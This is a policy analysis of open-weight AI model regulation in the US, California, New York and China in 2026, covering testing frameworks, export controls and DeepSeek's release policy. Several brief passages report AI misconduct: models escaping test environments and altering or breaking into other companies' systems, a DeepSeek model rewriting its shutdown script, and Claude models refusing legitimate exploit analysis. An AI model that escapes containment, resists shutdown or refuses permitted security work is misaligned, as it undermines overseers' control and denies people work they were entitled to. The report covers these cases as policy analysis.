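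The administration finished its testing framework about ten days later. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the framework covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks, and exempts open-weight models from US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

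The exemption may change little for now. By Raschka's measure, the best US open model trails the leading closed models by about six months in general ability, so it would probably not count as state of the art anyway. The exemption would start to matter if a US company published the weights of a model that matched the leading closed ones. A government would most want to test that release, because nobody could undo it.

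The state-of-the-art criterion can also miss dangerous models, because it compares a model only with the best current ones. By September GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Even without the exemption, a US open model with the same ability would escape testing under this criterion, because the best closed models are now more capable.

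### The argument over the exemption

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the exemption removed. He argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that any reason for supervising a closed model's safety applies equally to an open one. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting it skip the tests because its weights are open.

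Testing an open model is useful even though anyone can remove its safeguards, because tests also measure what the model can do, which matters more once the safeguards are gone. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 in this way. MacCarthy answers the usual objection, that testing removable safeguards is pointless, by arguing that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This answer is weaker because a closed developer can notice suspicious fine-tuning and ban the customer.

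MacCarthy accepts that testing has no force unless the government can ban a model that fails. He thinks it could, because most people get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, as bans have done with other illegal goods, but it would not apply to users and servers abroad. MacCarthy would rely on cooperation with China to deal with those, and would make passing US safety tests a condition of access to the American market.

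Three days before MacCarthy's article, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) emphasized instead what the country would lose by burdening open models. Its best example comes from July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators first turned to Claude models, which are American and closed, but these refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like carrying one out. The investigators made progress with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

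Brookings also argues that open models can run on local devices without the delay of a remote server, and that rules penalising them would leave the market to a few closed providers. It opposes a ban on Chinese models, comparing it to the tariffs that have kept Chinese electric cars out of the United States and, in its view, left American buyers with higher prices and less choice.

These are good reasons not to ban open models, but MacCarthy doesn't want a general ban either. The two positions conflict only over what happens when a model fails its test. If the government had blocked GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have lost a useful tool, and a tester would have had to weigh that loss against the attacks the model makes easier. Testing alone would not have harmed Hugging Face.

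### What export controls can reach

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only "at the right chokepoints". One such point is before publication, when the weights are still on the developer's machines. Controls applied after publication are usually too late, because US export rules generally do not cover published technology.

Computing power offers another way to control open-weight models, because large models need expensive hardware even to run. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. NTIA observed in 2024 that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective against them. This control does not reach small models or anyone who rents servers in a country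 that does not cooperate.

Commerce has so far focused on the hardware used for training. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that restricts the sale of US AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. It may slow the next Chinese open model, but it does not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

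If the government required a licence to publish weights, it would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The ruling may not cover weights, because people write and read source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

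### California and New York

The states have gone further than Congress, but they have not singled out open models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release the model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as launching a chatbot. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model is not covered unless they use more than 10^26 FLOP themselves.

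SB 53 also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline therefore excludes earlier AI models and does not change with each open release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it has no exemption for open weights either. But both laws will probably affect open models less, because many are trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will seldom learn of an incident to report.

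### Chinese open models

By late 2026, US policymakers had shifted their attention from open weights in general to Chinese ones. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese. Many measures were under discussion, but US officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its open models.

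| Measure | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models | Treasury and the White House science office | Under discussion in November |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers that steal American technology through distillation | Treasury | Raised in July, not used |
| A bill to promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Members of Congress | Advancing in September |
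| A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Two House committees | Recommended in November |
| Federal computing power for US developers of open models | The same committees' chairmen | Recommended in November |

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports the bill, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports the request for computing power. The proposed ban is one of 12 recommendations that Smalley (2026) lists in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The recommendations come from a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

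The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models will be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without saying where it came from. The comparison is imperfect because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers need not send any data to China, and the developer cannot switch the model off. Airbnb, one of the companies the committees investigated, told Reuters that it uses a few Chinese models, all through American providers that keep its data separate. But hidden flaws or biases in the weights would remain wherever the model runs, which is a reason to test Chinese models before using them in sensitive systems.

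Disclosure rules and procurement bans address companies' dependence on Chinese models and whatever may be hidden in them. They do not address misuse, because a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 will not disclose it. Adding more developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List would not prevent misuse either. Americans need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the list, but the listing does not restrict what they can download from them. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3.

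## China's rules on open models

McKernon and Cheng cover China in one sentence, writing that its AI regulations from 2019 to 2023 do not mention open-source models and therefore neither exempt them nor place extra requirements on them. This is correct for the most relevant regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. None of its 24 articles mentions open-source models.

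The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China, but not to companies, universities and research institutes that develop the technology without offering such a service. Alibaba therefore takes on no duty under the Measures merely by uploading the weights of one of its Qwen models. A company that runs the same weights behind a chatbot for Chinese users has to keep illegal content out of the answers, protect users' data and handle complaints. If the chatbot could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In the EU, by contrast, most duties for general-purpose models fall on the original developer.

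The review omits a Chinese requirement that limited the use of foreign open models. In February 2024, a national standards committee told companies that a public service built on someone else's base model had to use one already filed with the authorities. Llama 2 had not been filed, so a Chinese start-up could experiment with it but could not expect approval for a public chatbot based on it. The requirement also covered closed models, but it mattered more for open ones because Chinese companies could download them. It appeared in a technical document, which a survey of regulations would not cover.

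### Policy outside the regulations

Chinese policy had favoured openness for years by the time of the review. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan made "open source and openness" one of its basic principles, though the phrase did not then refer to model weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) points out that the plan predates the current wave of language models, and that its drafters had in mind open-source development and the sharing of advances across industries.

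Two groups of Chinese legal scholars also published draft AI laws in March and April 2024, around the time the review came out. Both drafts proposed reducing or removing legal liability for people who provide free, open-source AI, under certain conditions. Neither draft was an official bill or became law, but they show that Chinese legal scholars were considering the same kind of exemption that the EU had just adopted. A reader would not learn this from the review.

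The same standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version warns that flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open release can make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The framework is guidance, so developers are not required to act on these warnings.

### Xi's speech and the unsettled balance

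On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk, because in the next of his four points Xi called for more awareness of risk and for secure, controllable AI, and he ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control. The Interim Measures likewise commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

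Webster also argues that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, so its inaction over DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggests that officials did not find the risk unacceptable. This is a reasonable inference, but the inaction might also mean that no agency was responsible for measuring the risk.

Open models benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world and undercutting the prices of American developers. They may also bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. A start-up without enough chips to both serve millions of users and train its next model can publish the weights of its current one and let others pay to run it.

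Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to turn against open models once dissidents can use them to get round state controls, though outsiders often predict it will. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor users, whether or not they use AI. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and the hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. The hardware argument will weaken as small models improve, but the other two don't depend on what a model can do.

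Webster takes cyberattacks on Chinese interests more seriously as a possible trigger. That case has grown stronger since the article appeared in August, because GLM-5.3 has overtaken the models it discusses. A criminal can use a Chinese open model against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one. So the government's treatment of open release in October, with GLM-5.3 already available, is better evidence of its priorities than the speech.

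### What Announcement No. 48 covers

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Officials had worked on the draft for months. In July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a report that the Ministry of Commerce was consulting the main AI and chip companies.

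The draft would ban some exports, including AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code, and large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for data related to national security and the foundations of the economy. It would require a licence to export AI techniques for finding software vulnerabilities, and models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

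Other large models would need a licence if they are powerful enough. The main text of the announcement gives no thresholds and leaves the technical details to an annex. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability among the world's top ten. Meeting any one of them is enough, according to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine Southern Window.

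The compute figure is the same as in Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53. The ranking criterion covers efficient models that fall below the other two thresholds. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Which models the criterion covered would depend heavily on the ranking officials used, since open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. A ranking is also better suited to protecting a technological lead than to preventing misuse, because a model can drop to eleventh place without becoming less useful to an attacker. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced.

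### How the draft treats open release

The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which Rong puts above the parameter threshold, but not Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0, which is also above it.

The commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that companies publishing AI technology as open source in future would get an automatic licence more or less as soon as they reported the export (Xie and Huang [谢、黄], 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Officials would know about each release but would not normally stop it.

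The spokesperson said the general test for everything else is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a user in Brazil sends a question to a model on a server in Shanghai, only the answer leaves China, and the user cannot copy or alter the model. Online access therefore falls outside the controls even if the model is restricted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise reports that the proposals cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces.

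| How a model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights already published | Not covered |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
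| Unpublished restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, which officials can refuse |

Under the draft, a developer would therefore need permission to give a restricted model's weights to one foreign company, but would get it automatically when releasing them to everyone. This makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from taking over Chinese technology than as a way to prevent misuse, because the developer knows who a single customer is but not who downloads public weights. Rong traces part of the draft's origin to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Cui Fan, a professor of trade, similarly told Global Times that regular updates to the list help prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced technology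 (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

The US Commerce Department had done nearly the opposite in June by restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models through an online service. But neither government restricted published weights.

The draft does address misuse, through its proposed ban on malicious-code technology. The ministry said attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and warned of the harm if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. It is unclear how the ban would apply to general models. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, although its developers built it as an all-purpose model. If officials treated a successor as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, it would be restricted, and an open release would get an automatic licence. If they treated it as malicious-code technology, it would be banned,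 and a lawyer who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies cannot export banned technologies at all. The same ability could fit either description, so Beijing could use the ban to block an open release without changing its stated support for openness.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The announcement also created a temporary procedure, effective immediately, that requires companies to register on a Ministry of Commerce website before they export any listed technology. It lasts until the revised list comes into force. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The ministry asks for the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

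Those questions fit a sale between two companies. An open-weight release has no single recipient or destination and usually no price, but it does involve a licence. The MIT licence that DeepSeek uses lets anyone in the world run and alter the model, which is presumably why the procedure applies to open releases.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. Some English reports made this sound like official clearance. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the passage as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", but the Chinese text describes formalities followed by a release and doesn't mention anyone granting rights. Neither company immediately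 commented. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

The episode is mainly evidence that registration can be quick. It gives no reason to think anyone tested the models for dangerous abilities, because the form covers the transaction, not safety.

### DeepSeek's policy for releasing weights

The most detailed Chinese rules on the safety of open release now come from a developer, DeepSeek. On 3 December 2026, the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek says it will keep publishing weights, but an online launch and a release of weights now need separate approvals. A model approved for the website may therefore never become available to download.

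The company assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open model available at the time and with the leading closed ones.

| Level | Ability in a given area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Standard procedures |
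| L2 | Equal to or better than the best open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | Release only if the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines, plus approval by the ethics committee |

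Judging each area separately is sensible because a model with a mediocre average can still be the best available at one dangerous task. L1 resembles a marginal-risk test that uses the best open model as the baseline.

A release can add risk through lower cost as well as greater ability. In AISI's simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what GLM-5.2 did. A model slightly weaker than the best open one could still let criminals attack far more targets for the same money, but a comparison of ability alone would put it in L1. As in any marginal-risk test, the baseline also moves as new open models come out, so DeepSeek could release a model next year under standard procedures even if it would need committee approval today. That makes the red lines important, since they are supposed to mark a fixed level of danger.

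DeepSeek will also test models without the filters that protect its online service, since those filters are not included with the weights. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A realistic test of the worst case would also fine-tune the model to remove its trained refusals.

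Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies its policy. The company relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. It does promise that each future release will come with a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, and it requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them. The ethics committee is internal and has at least seven members. DeepSeek's policy does not bind Z.ai and Moonshot, whose open models were the strongest of 2026 at cyberattacks, and a model that DeepSeek holds back may have a downloadable rival within months.
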